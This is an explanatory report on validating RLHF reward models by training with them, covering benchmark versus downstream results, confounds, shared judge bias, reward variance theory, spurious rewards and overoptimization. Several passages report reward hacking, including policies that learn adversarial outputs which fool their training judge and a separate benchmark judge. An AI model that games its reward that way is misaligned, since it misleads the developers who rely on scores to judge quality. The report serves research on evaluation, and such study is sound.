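# Validating reward models by training with them: confounds and circular evaluation

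## What is tested when a reward model is validated by training with it

A reward model scores responses to prompts. Developers use the scores to train language models on qualities that no program can check, such as whether an answer is helpful or well written, because people cannot rate every response a model produces during training. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), even when another language model supplies the feedback.

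A developer can test a reward model in two ways. The first is a static benchmark, a fixed set of responses with labels marking the better ones, where the developer counts how often the reward model agrees with the labels. The second is downstream validation, which means training a language model with the reward model and measuring how good the result is. The benchmark takes far less compute, so the practical question is whether a reward model that scores a few points higher on it will also train a better assistant.

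A reward model's benchmark scores may not predict how well a language model trained with it will perform. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter language model with each of two reward models that were almost level on three benchmarks (74.1% against 74.7%, 87.9% against 88.5%, and 65.2% against 65.1%). The scores from the reward model rose steadily in both runs. Average performance on tests of general chat, science, coding and instruction following kept improving with the first reward model but collapsed with the second, which was slightly ahead on two of the three benchmarks.

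That counts against the benchmarks, but the conclusion rests on a downstream comparison, which itself depends on many factors.

### From reward model to reported score

Most static benchmarks report pairwise accuracy. Each item holds a prompt $x$, a better response $y^+$ and a worse response $y^-$. Over $N$ items, the accuracy of a reward model $r$ is

$$\mathrm{Acc}(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i, y_i^+) > r(x_i, y_i^-)\big]$$

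where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Guessing gives 50%. Nothing enters the calculation except the reward model, the responses and the labels.

Downstream validation involves more steps. The developer picks a starting policy (the "policy" is the language model being trained) and an optimizer, the algorithm that changes the policy so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model. The trained policy then answers a set of test prompts, an evaluator scores the answers, and the average becomes the reported score.

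What the optimizer tries to maximise is usually some version of this objective:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ from the training set $D$ and over the policy's responses $y$ to them, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The second term is a penalty on the KL distance, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It measures in nats how far the policy's output has moved from where it began. The coefficient $\beta$, the KL strength, sets the weight of the penalty. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its starting point, and some teams set $\beta$ to zero.

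The formula does not include true quality. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit by distinguishing the proxy reward that the optimizer uses from the ground truth reward that people care about. Training raises the proxy reward in the hope that the ground truth reward will rise too. Past some point, the reward model's score often keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization.

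Four methods of putting a reward model to use come up again and again:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization) samples responses from the current policy, shifts probability towards those that score better than expected, and limits the size of each update.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several responses to the same prompt. It credits each with its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
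- DPO (direct preference optimization) needs only the reward model's choice between two responses. It makes the winner more probable relative to the loser, measuring both against a frozen reference policy. Offline DPO reuses a fixed set of pairs, while online DPO keeps drawing new pairs from the current policy.
- Best-of-N involves no training. The policy writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The standard formula for its KL distance is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 1.8 nats for N = 16.

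These methods use different information from the reward model's scores. Basic PPO uses the size of each score. GRPO uses only how a response scores relative to the others in its group, DPO uses only which of two responses scores higher, and best-of-N uses only which response scores highest. A reward model whose scores are well ordered but badly scaled could therefore do well under one method and poorly under another.

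The evaluator at the end of the chain can be a panel of people, a program that checks answers, or, very often, an LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to grade a response or choose between two. LLM judges are cheap and fast, but they have known biases. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists sensitivity to answer order, length, style, and resemblance to the judge's own output. LLM judges also serve as reward models, and this report calls them training judges when they do.

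Many recent reward models work from a rubric, a list of written criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. If the rubric has K criteria $c_1, \dots, c_K$ and a verifier model $v$ returns 1 when the response meets a criterion and 0 when it does not, the simplest score is the share of criteria that the response meets:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v(x, y, c_k)$$

A criterion-following reward model takes a rubric, checklist or principle as input and is supposed to score by it.

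Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, evaluated rubrics of this kind both on static tests and by training with them. Their method for writing rubrics averaged 79.2% over nine static test sets, against 76.0% for the best earlier method. They then trained three small Qwen models with GRPO, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to check responses against the rubrics and GPT-4.1 to score the trained policies. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which reports how often a judge prefers the policy's answers to those of a reference model, the 7-billion-parameter policy's length-corrected score rose from 29.1% to 38.5% with the new rubrics and to 35.7% with the earlier method's. When training started from Qwen3-4B instead, the two methods reached 43.95% and 43.71%. The new method's lead fell from 2.8 points to 0.24, although the rubric methods, optimizer and judge were the same. The smaller gap may be no larger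 than the difference between two runs of the same recipe.

### Three claims and the evidence each needs

Yang and colleagues conclude that better rubrics translate into better downstream performance. *RubricArmor* (2026), which tests its own rubric generator in much the same way, draws the same conclusion. This conclusion combines several claims, and the evidence for one of them does not support the others.

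The most modest claim is that this reward model works in this training recipe. To support it, a developer compares the trained policy with the starting policy on the same prompts, over more than one training run, using an evaluator that reliably detects real improvement. The claim covers only that starting policy, optimizer and settings. Improvement is also weak evidence that the particular reward model is a good one. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, every rubric method improved every starting policy on every measure, even the crudest method, which prompts a model to write a rubric in one go. A useful control is therefore to train with a deliberately plain reward model in the same pipeline, which shows how much of the gain any sensible reward would have brought.

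A stronger claim, that reward model A is better than reward model B, requires the rest of the chain to be the same for both or equally well suited to both, which is hard to arrange. Each reward model also needs several runs, and the gap between A and B has to exceed the spread among runs with the same reward model. The result can also depend on when the policies are measured. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using as reward models two versions of a judge that reasons before it answers, one fine-tuned for the task and one off the shelf. They rated the policies on an Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into a rating. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge reached the higher peak, 803 points, but by the last checkpoint, at step 460, it had dropped to 501, while the other policy was at 542.

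The broadest claim is that benchmark scores predict training value in general. Each reward model is one data point for this claim, however many test prompts are used. Two reward models give only one comparison, and a worthless benchmark would rank them correctly half the time. Supporting the claim requires training with many reward models of different kinds, at least once each, and showing that the correlation between benchmark score and outcome holds when the starting policy and the optimizer change.

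Studies that train policies with many reward models find that how well benchmark accuracy predicts the outcome depends on the benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports GRPO runs with 17 reward models from one starting policy. Accuracy on a benchmark of cultural awareness accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the outcome, compared with less than 10% for accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark. Shang and colleagues trained four policies with 13 reward models each, and the rank correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The optimization method also matters. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models of varying quality by flipping some of the labels in their training data, then used each in turn as the ground truth.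 Accuracy correlated with the outcome at 0.75 under best-of-N and at 0.61 under PPO. Validating a benchmark with best-of-N, which takes less compute, therefore doesn't establish that it predicts the results of training.

### Confounds and circularity

A confound is anything other than the reward model that could have produced the difference in the reported scores. Wen and colleagues point out that when a trained policy behaves badly, testing that policy cannot show whether the reward model or the optimization caused the behavior.

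Suppose that reward models A and B rank all possible responses in the same order, so they have the same pairwise accuracy on any benchmark. B's scores run from 0 to 1, and A's run from −10 to 10, with each A score equal to 20 times the B score, minus 10. A team trains one policy with each model using PPO and, to keep the comparison fair, sets the KL penalty coefficient β to 0.05 for both. Relative to the scores, the penalty is then 20 times as heavy for B as for A. The policy trained with B changes little and wins 51% of comparisons with the starting policy, while the one trained with A wins 60%. The team concludes that A is the better reward model, but the difference comes from using the same β for both. If the team had set β to 0.0025 for B, the two objectives would have had the same optimum.

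Circularity is a separate problem that arises in scoring when the reward model and the evaluating judge have the same mistake or preference, called a shared error. The reward model can then look good whether or not quality improved. Suppose a reward model gives extra credit to answers that end with a summary, and the judge also favors them. After training, the policy adds a needless summary to 30% of its answers and is otherwise unchanged. If the judge always picks the version with the summary and splits evenly on the rest, the trained policy wins 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% of comparisons with the starting policy. With readers who are indifferent to summaries, it would win 50%. Adding more runs and prompts would make the 65% estimate more precise without correcting the shared error.

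In Yang and colleagues' design, the policy could have learned preferences shared by the training and evaluation models, because GPT-4.1-mini supplied the rewards and GPT-4.1, from the same developer and generation, supplied the final scores. The gains may still be real, since the length correction removes one common bias and a verifier that checks specific criteria has less room for bias than a judge without set criteria. But the win rates alone cannot show how much of the gain a reader would notice. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes policies that learned to write adversarial outputs for their training judge. Those outputs also scored well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark with an LLM judge. As a precaution, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses one model for the training rewards and a different developer's model for evaluation,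 and *Autorubric* (2026) describes a run with rewards from a Gemini model and a second grading by a GPT model.

### Why static accuracy does not settle the matter

Despite these difficulties, training with a reward model can reveal faults that a static benchmark understates, because the benchmark measures agreement on responses that somebody has already collected, while training searches for responses that score highly. Pairwise accuracy counts every error equally, so a fault that affects one benchmark pair in a thousand lowers it by at most a tenth of a percentage point, whatever its effect in training. If the policy already writes such responses occasionally and the reward model gives them the highest scores, the optimizer will make them common. If the policy almost never writes them, the fault may be harmless. Shang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified policy, showing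 that over a limited stretch of training, wrong scores for sufficiently improbable responses hardly change the result. They also prove that some errors help, since a score that is too low for a mediocre response can keep the policy from settling on it.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) consider performance after training the ultimate test of a reward model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) conclude that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

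Raychev and colleagues offer the most direct recent evidence that the two tests can rank judges differently. Judges that reason before giving a verdict were more accurate on the static test at every size than judges that give only a verdict, but the policies trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. Among the reasoning judges, a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

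The evaluator, however, was itself an answer-only judge. It had also labelled the training data for all the reward models and came from the same Qwen3 family, so shared preferences could account for part of the reversal. A larger Qwen3 model, given 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings, preferred the answer-only side in 42 of them, about what chance would produce.

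## Choosing the starting policy

Developers often validate a reward model by training a single starting policy with it. The result may not carry over to other policies, because the reward model affects training only through its scores for the responses the policy generates. A reward model that separates one policy's good responses from its bad ones may give nearly identical scores to all of another policy's responses. Some policies also improve under almost any reward, even a random one, which can make a poor reward model look useful.

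### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace much of the dependence on the policy to reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model's scores spread over the responses a given policy is likely to produce. For a reward model $r$, a policy $\pi$ and a prompt $x$, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

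where $y$ and $y'$ are independent responses from the policy. The last expression is half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses.

Unlike accuracy, reward variance depends on the gaps between the scores and on how often the policy writes each response, so the same reward model can have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Multiplying the scores of a low-variance reward model does not solve the problem, because in practice an optimizer estimates each update from a few sampled responses, and the multiplication enlarges the noise in that estimate along with the signal.

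Their first theorem puts a floor under training time. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the policy's average true reward on some prompt has risen by $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $D$ is the set of training prompts, and $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL strength, the maximum response length and how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its parameters. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the floor rises by a factor of ten. The same floor applies to the reward model's own score, and it holds with or without a KL penalty.

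The proof starts from the case where all the likely responses score about the same, so the reward variance is low. The gradient is then close to zero, and policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO shift very little probability from one response to another. Razin and colleagues show that the gradient also cannot grow quickly after a few steps, because the higher derivatives of the objective are close to zero too. The policy's parameters barely move, so neither the true reward nor the reward model's score can rise fast.

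### Accurate reward models that train slowly

The second theorem holds because accuracy puts no limit on how small the gaps between scores can be. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long. There is also a reward model that misorders nearly every pair of responses but makes training fast, because it scores one good response much higher than everything else. Training time with this model is at most proportional to $1/\pi_0(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the good response, so the starting policy must already produce $y$ occasionally. The full theorem covers almost any pair of accuracy values, so at nearly every level of accuracy, training is fast with some reward models and slow with others.

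Suppose a policy answers a prompt weakly 80% of the time and well 20% of the time, and never writes gibberish. Reward model A scores gibberish at −1, weak answers at 0.90 and good answers at 0.92, so it orders all three pairs correctly. Reward model B scores weak answers at 0, gibberish at 0.5 and good answers at 1, so it orders one of the three pairs incorrectly. For this policy, the reward variance is 0.16 × 0.02² = 0.000064 with A and 0.16 with B, a ratio of 2,500. The theorem's lower bound on training time is about 14 times as high for A. If each kind of answer has its own adjustable parameter and there is no KL penalty, the time can be calculated exactly, and A needs 50 times as long as B to produce the same improvement. A is slower because most of its reward range separates gibberish from the other answers, and this policy never writes gibberish.

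By contrast, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, because best-of-N picks the highest-scoring response whether it leads by 0.02 or by 1.

### Different policies, different best reward models

According to the third theorem, one reward model can be better for one group of starting policies and another better for a different group, even when all the policies have the same average true reward. The proof uses two good responses and two reward models, one that gives a high score only to the first response and one that gives a high score only to the second. Training is fast when the starting policy already writes the response that the reward model scores highly, and slow when it almost never does.

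Suppose a good answer to a prompt is either a worked example or a short proof, each with a true reward of 1, and a weak answer has a true reward of 0. One reward model gives 1 only to worked examples, another gives 1 only to short proofs, and both give 0 to everything else. They are equally accurate. A policy that writes weak answers 80% of the time, worked examples 19.99% of the time and proofs 0.01% of the time has a reward variance of 0.16 under the examples-only reward model and 0.0001 under the proofs-only one. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, raising the policy's average true reward from 0.2 to 0.3 takes about 1.5 units of training time with the examples-only reward model and roughly 5,000 with the proofs-only one. Swapping the policy's frequencies of worked examples and proofs reverses the result. A team that tested both reward models using only one of these policies would wrongly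 conclude that one reward model is much better than the other.

The second and third theorems assume a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible response to every prompt. A real network shares its parameters across responses, so rewarding one good answer also makes similar answers more likely, which can make a rare response common. The theorems don't establish how much this sharing narrows the gap between reward models.

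All three theorems also assume exact gradients, which average over every response the policy could write. Real optimizers estimate the gradient from a few samples. At eight responses per prompt, an answer with a probability of 0.01% appears about once in 1,250 prompts, so sampling could make the problem worse than the theory suggests. The second and third theorems show only that certain reward models exist. Experiments are needed to find out whether the reward models people use differ this much.

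### How much variance matters in practice

Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on example responses and used it as the starting policy. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true standard in place of human raters. They then trained five reward models on preference data that ArmoRM had labelled. The five differed in the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the starting policy. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses by other models. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with the same ranking but smaller gaps between its scores.

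| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

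They trained the policy three times with each reward model, and each run made six passes over the prompts. The optimizer was RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which credits each response with its score minus the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. Training with the perfectly accurate reward model with compressed scores raised true reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate ones. During the first couple of passes, training with one of the trained reward models raised ArmoRM's score more than training on ArmoRM directly.

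After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain in true reward, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own responses and −0.51 when measured on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy best predicted the gain in true reward, with a correlation of 0.94.

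These correlations rest on six reward models, and the artificially constructed one strongly influences them. As the table shows, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses put the other five in exactly the same order, so only the constructed model separates their effects. The experiment confirms that low variance can make an accurate reward model work poorly, but it is weak evidence that variance matters more than accuracy among reward models that people would actually train. Razin and colleagues note that the negative correlations for accuracy depend on which reward models are compared.

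Accuracy on static benchmarks, which mostly contain responses from other models, can also be a poor guide to how well a reward model works in training. In the table, the reward model with the lowest accuracy on UltraFeedback had the highest accuracy on the policy's own responses. Those with high accuracy on UltraFeedback and low accuracy on the policy's responses gave poor results when used for training and tended to cause overoptimization.

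In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families with each of four public reward models, again with three runs for each combination. The reward models scored between 65.4 and 90.9 on RewardBench, a widely used static benchmark. The reward model that gave the largest gain in true reward differed between policies, and it was not always the most accurate one. RM-Gemma-2B, which scored lowest on the benchmark, had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in the reward used for training. High variance speeds up training toward whatever the reward model scores highly, but RM-Gemma-2B was too inaccurate for that rise to carry over to true reward.

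Accuracy matters more as training goes on. When Razin and colleagues trained for long enough with an imperfect reward model, true reward levelled off sooner than it did with ArmoRM and sometimes fell. The more accurate reward models also usually reached a given level of true reward at a smaller KL distance from the starting policy. Short validation runs therefore favor reward models with high variance more than long runs do.

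### Lineage and training prompts

Malik and colleagues report the largest set of results on the match between reward model and policy. They built the static benchmark RewardBench 2 and checked it against both best-of-N and PPO. For best-of-N, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven test sets covering mathematics, coding, instruction following, factual recall and general chat. Each of 113 reward models then selected one response per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of the responses it selected was 0.87.

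This result was clear partly because the policy was fairly weak. Malik and colleagues also tried generating responses with stronger models, but then too many of the 16 responses were correct for the choice among them to reveal much about the reward model. If a starting policy already answers nearly all the test prompts correctly, a good reward model has no room to stand out.

The PPO experiments trained the same Tulu model with 17 reward models and scored the results on nine tasks. The starting policy averaged 54.1, and training it with DPO on the same preference data raised the average to 60.3.

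| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, matching prompts | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Three built on Tulu models, matching prompts, poor scores | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu models, trained on other prompts | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |

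Among the nine reward models that matched the policy and scored at least 49.8, benchmark score was almost unrelated to how well the trained policies performed. The correlation, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.26, and the policies ended within 1.2 points of each other. Two of the nine share the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs, yet their policies differed by 0.8 points. The benchmark did identify the very poor reward models, some of which Malik and colleagues deliberately trained on reversed preferences.

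The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results under best-of-16, yet the policies trained with them barely improved on the starting point. In the closest comparison, which holds the preference data, learning rate and number of epochs constant, the policy trained with a Llama-based reward model scored 56.4, while the policies trained with two Tulu-based reward models scored 59.5 and 60.3. Reward models built on Tulu but trained only on prompts from another collection also did worse than the nine matched ones, by a smaller margin. Lowering the KL strength from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not remove the gap between lineages. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the PPO results with scores on other static benchmarks.

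A reward model that looks weak in downstream validation may therefore be a good one from a different model family than the policy. The cause of this lineage effect is not settled. In a separate test, Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to rank the outputs of their own base model higher than other reward models do. This shows that lineage affects the scores, but it does not explain the failure under PPO. Another possible cause is that the scores vary little across Tulu's responses. Measuring this spread for each pair of reward model and policy would take little compute.

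Three features of the design limit the conclusions. All 17 runs started from one policy, so nobody knows whether the Llama-based reward models would have come out ahead with a Llama policy. Malik and colleagues also used only reward models with the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into units) as the policy, because mixing tokenizers complicates the software. The "mismatched" models are therefore closely related, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct were both trained from the Llama 3.1 base model, and the experiment did not cover more distant pairs. Finally, each PPO score comes from the best intermediate checkpoint over a variety of hyperparameters. A reward model whose policy peaks and then collapses can score as well as one whose policy stays at its peak, which may partly explain why the nine results are so close.

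### Policies that improve whatever the reward

A mismatched policy can make a good reward model look bad, but the choice of policy can also make a bad one look good. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program normally rewards each response that reaches the correct answer. They replaced this reward with progressively worse substitutes and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems on which the model scored 49.4% before this training.

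| What the reward was for | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss for each response) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct ones. A new reward signal that raised this policy's accuracy by 20 points would have done no better than the coin toss.

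Shao and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the model's existing tendency to work through problems in Python code. Before training, 65% of its responses did so, although it could not run the code. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for responses in ordinary language. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%. Forcing every response to open with a sentence announcing a solution in Python raised accuracy to 64.4% without training.

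A random reward can strengthen a model's existing habit because GRPO clips its updates. On average, random rewards raise a response's probability as often as they lower it, so the effects should cancel. But clipping limits how far a token's probability can move relative to its previous value, and Shao and colleagues derive that this leaves a net push towards what the model already tends to do. When they switched clipping off, accuracy no longer improved reliably, but rose or fell depending on the random seed.

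The same spurious rewards mostly failed on other model families. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models trained on them stayed flat or got worse, and the OLMo models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Shao and colleagues also retested two published methods that need few or no labels. Both worked on Qwen models but often brought no gain on others. In their February 2026 revision, they add that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models do not reflect real improvements in capability.

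Other researchers dispute the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and attributed them to contamination, meaning that the test problems and their solutions were in the model's training data. The main evidence, as reported in the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and that only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that spurious rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

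*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead links the effect to entropy, the spread of the policy's output distribution. It argues that clipped training under random rewards mainly changes how concentrated that distribution is. *Checking the Checkers* lists further evidence against the original explanation, namely that the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal and that gains also appear on non-Qwen models. The review leaves the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

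More recent work makes the divide between model families less sharp. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results depended strongly on whether the prompts also included an instruction to solve a math problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. If an instruction can already elicit useful behavior from a policy, some random updates may make that behavior more common.

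The competing explanations call for different precautions when testing a reward model. If contamination is the cause, a benchmark newer than the policy solves the problem. On AIME 2025, which was held after the training data for every model in *Spurious Rewards* had been collected, the substitute rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers worked clearly better. If the cause is a dormant habit, a new benchmark is not enough, because the habit may help on new problems too. Switching to Llama does not guarantee a clean test either, because random rewards sometimes work outside the Qwen family. Only training the same policy with random rewards can show how much it improves without any information from the reward.

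Part of the apparent gain can also come from underestimating the starting model's accuracy. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several reported gains from reinforcement learning, including those in *Spurious Rewards*, rest on baselines that were too low, and that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with better prompting. Results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B support this argument. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat template substantially lowers the base model's accuracy. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team that ran the original experiments, reports that a meaningless prompt raised the model's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points over the default prompt without any training, which is close to the gain from random rewards.

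### Higher training reward, worse policy

All these experiments used mathematics problems with checkable answers. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write long, open-ended research reports. GPT-4.1-mini scored the reports against rubrics, some of which another model rewrote as training progressed. Because the starting point was a Qwen model, they ran a control with random rewards. Both versions of their rubric reward beat it, so the rubrics contributed something beyond the effect of random rewards, at least in this setting.

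Other experiments varied the starting policy but kept the reinforcement learning data and settings the same. One run started from Qwen3-8B, and others started after supervised fine-tuning on search sessions written by GPT-5. The run without fine-tuning reached the highest training reward, but its downstream scores were far lower. It did worse than a run fine-tuned on only 5% of the data, and it made many more search calls than the run fine-tuned on all of it.

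Shao, Asai and colleagues suggest three possible causes. The rubrics in the final tests came from other sources, such as medical experts, and may have covered qualities that the training rubrics left out. The final judges were different models from GPT-4.1-mini, and the policy may have learned to score well with one particular judge. The starting policy may also have been too weak. If all of its answers to a prompt are poor, the judge may choose between them on irrelevant features because they don't really differ in quality. Reward variance could then be high while training still teaches the policy the wrong things. They did not test these explanations against each other.

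When runs shared a starting model, a rise in training reward usually came with better downstream scores. Training reward can therefore help track a run or compare runs from the same starting policy, but it cannot rank runs from different starting policies.

The policy that scores best before training is not always the best starting point. Shao, Asai and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model an extra round of training on its own highest-scoring sessions. The extra round made the model slightly better before reinforcement learning, but afterwards it scored lower than the version without the extra round on two of the benchmarks.

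### Policies and controls to include

A comparison of reward models needs starting policies from at least two families with different pretraining data, such as Qwen and Llama or OLMo. Two sizes of Qwen would not be enough, because models from the same family tended to respond alike in the experiments on spurious rewards. Every reward model should train every policy, with results reported for each combination. Suppose that a Llama-based reward model gives scores of 60 with a Llama policy and 55 with a Qwen policy, while a Qwen-based one gives 57 and 58. Both average 57.5, which hides that each reward model beats the other when the policy comes from its own family. A test on only one policy would have favored the reward model from the same family.

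Before training, the developer can sample several responses per training prompt from each starting policy, put the reward models' scores on a common scale, and measure the variance of each model's scores. If some of these responses have trustworthy labels, the developer can also use them to measure each reward model's accuracy on the policy's own output. This takes far less compute than a training run and can flag a pairing of policy and reward model that is likely to train slowly. It does not replace the training run, because the evidence that variance and accuracy together predict the outcome comes from few reward models.

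Each policy also needs a control run with random rewards, using the same prompts, optimizer, KL strength and number of steps as the real runs. Shuffling the reward model's scores among the responses to each prompt is one way to do this, since it keeps the scores' distribution but removes their information. If reward model A brings a gain of 8 points, reward model B 7 and the shuffled scores 6, then about 2 points of A's gain and 1 point of B's depend on the content of the scores. The control needs repeating as much as the real runs do, because Shao, Li and colleagues saw results under random rewards vary widely between seeds when clipping was off.

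The last control is the starting policy without further training. It should be tested with the same chat template and test prompts as the trained policies, after a serious effort to find additional prompting that improves its responses. For a base model that has not learned to follow instructions, that prompting should include a few worked examples. If better prompting alone closes most of the gap with the trained policies, training mainly made the policy do by default what it could already do when prompted well, and a much worse reward model might have achieved the same.

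## Choosing the optimizer, the KL strength and the stopping point

The same reward model can look helpful or harmful depending on which optimizer a developer uses, how strongly the policy is held near its starting point, and when training stops. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 policy with 1.5 billion parameters to follow general instructions. Before training, the evaluator preferred its answers to human-written ones 37.8% of the time. Training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, lowered this win rate to 26.9%. With the same reward model, a more cautious optimizer raised it to 48.6%. This optimizer gives less weight to a response if a small change in the reward model would move the response's score to the other side of the group's average.

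### How the ranking of two reward models can reverse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes as optimization continues. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized GPT-3 policies against them using best-of-N or PPO. The gold reward, which is the large model's score, rose at first and later fell.

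Two simple curves fitted the results. If $d$ is the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward is

$$Q_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad Q_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ describes how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ describes how much the reward model's errors reduce quality as optimization continues. Both depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but their β is unrelated to the KL strength β. They chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and confirmed that it predicted results up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve does not hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope would be infinite.

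Suppose that reward model A has $a = 1.0$ and $b = 0.10$, while B has $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.05$. A brings faster gains, but B has fewer errors for the optimizer to exploit. The best-of-N curve gives these gains in quality:

| KL distance (nats) | $d$ | Gain with A | Gain with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.84 | 1.36 | 1.17 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 3 | 2.10 | 1.95 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 25 | 5 | 2.50 | 2.75 |
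| 36 | 6 | 2.40 | 3.00 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.60 | 3.20 |

Teams that measure correctly will conclude that A is better if they stop at 9 nats and that B is better if they stop at 36 nats.

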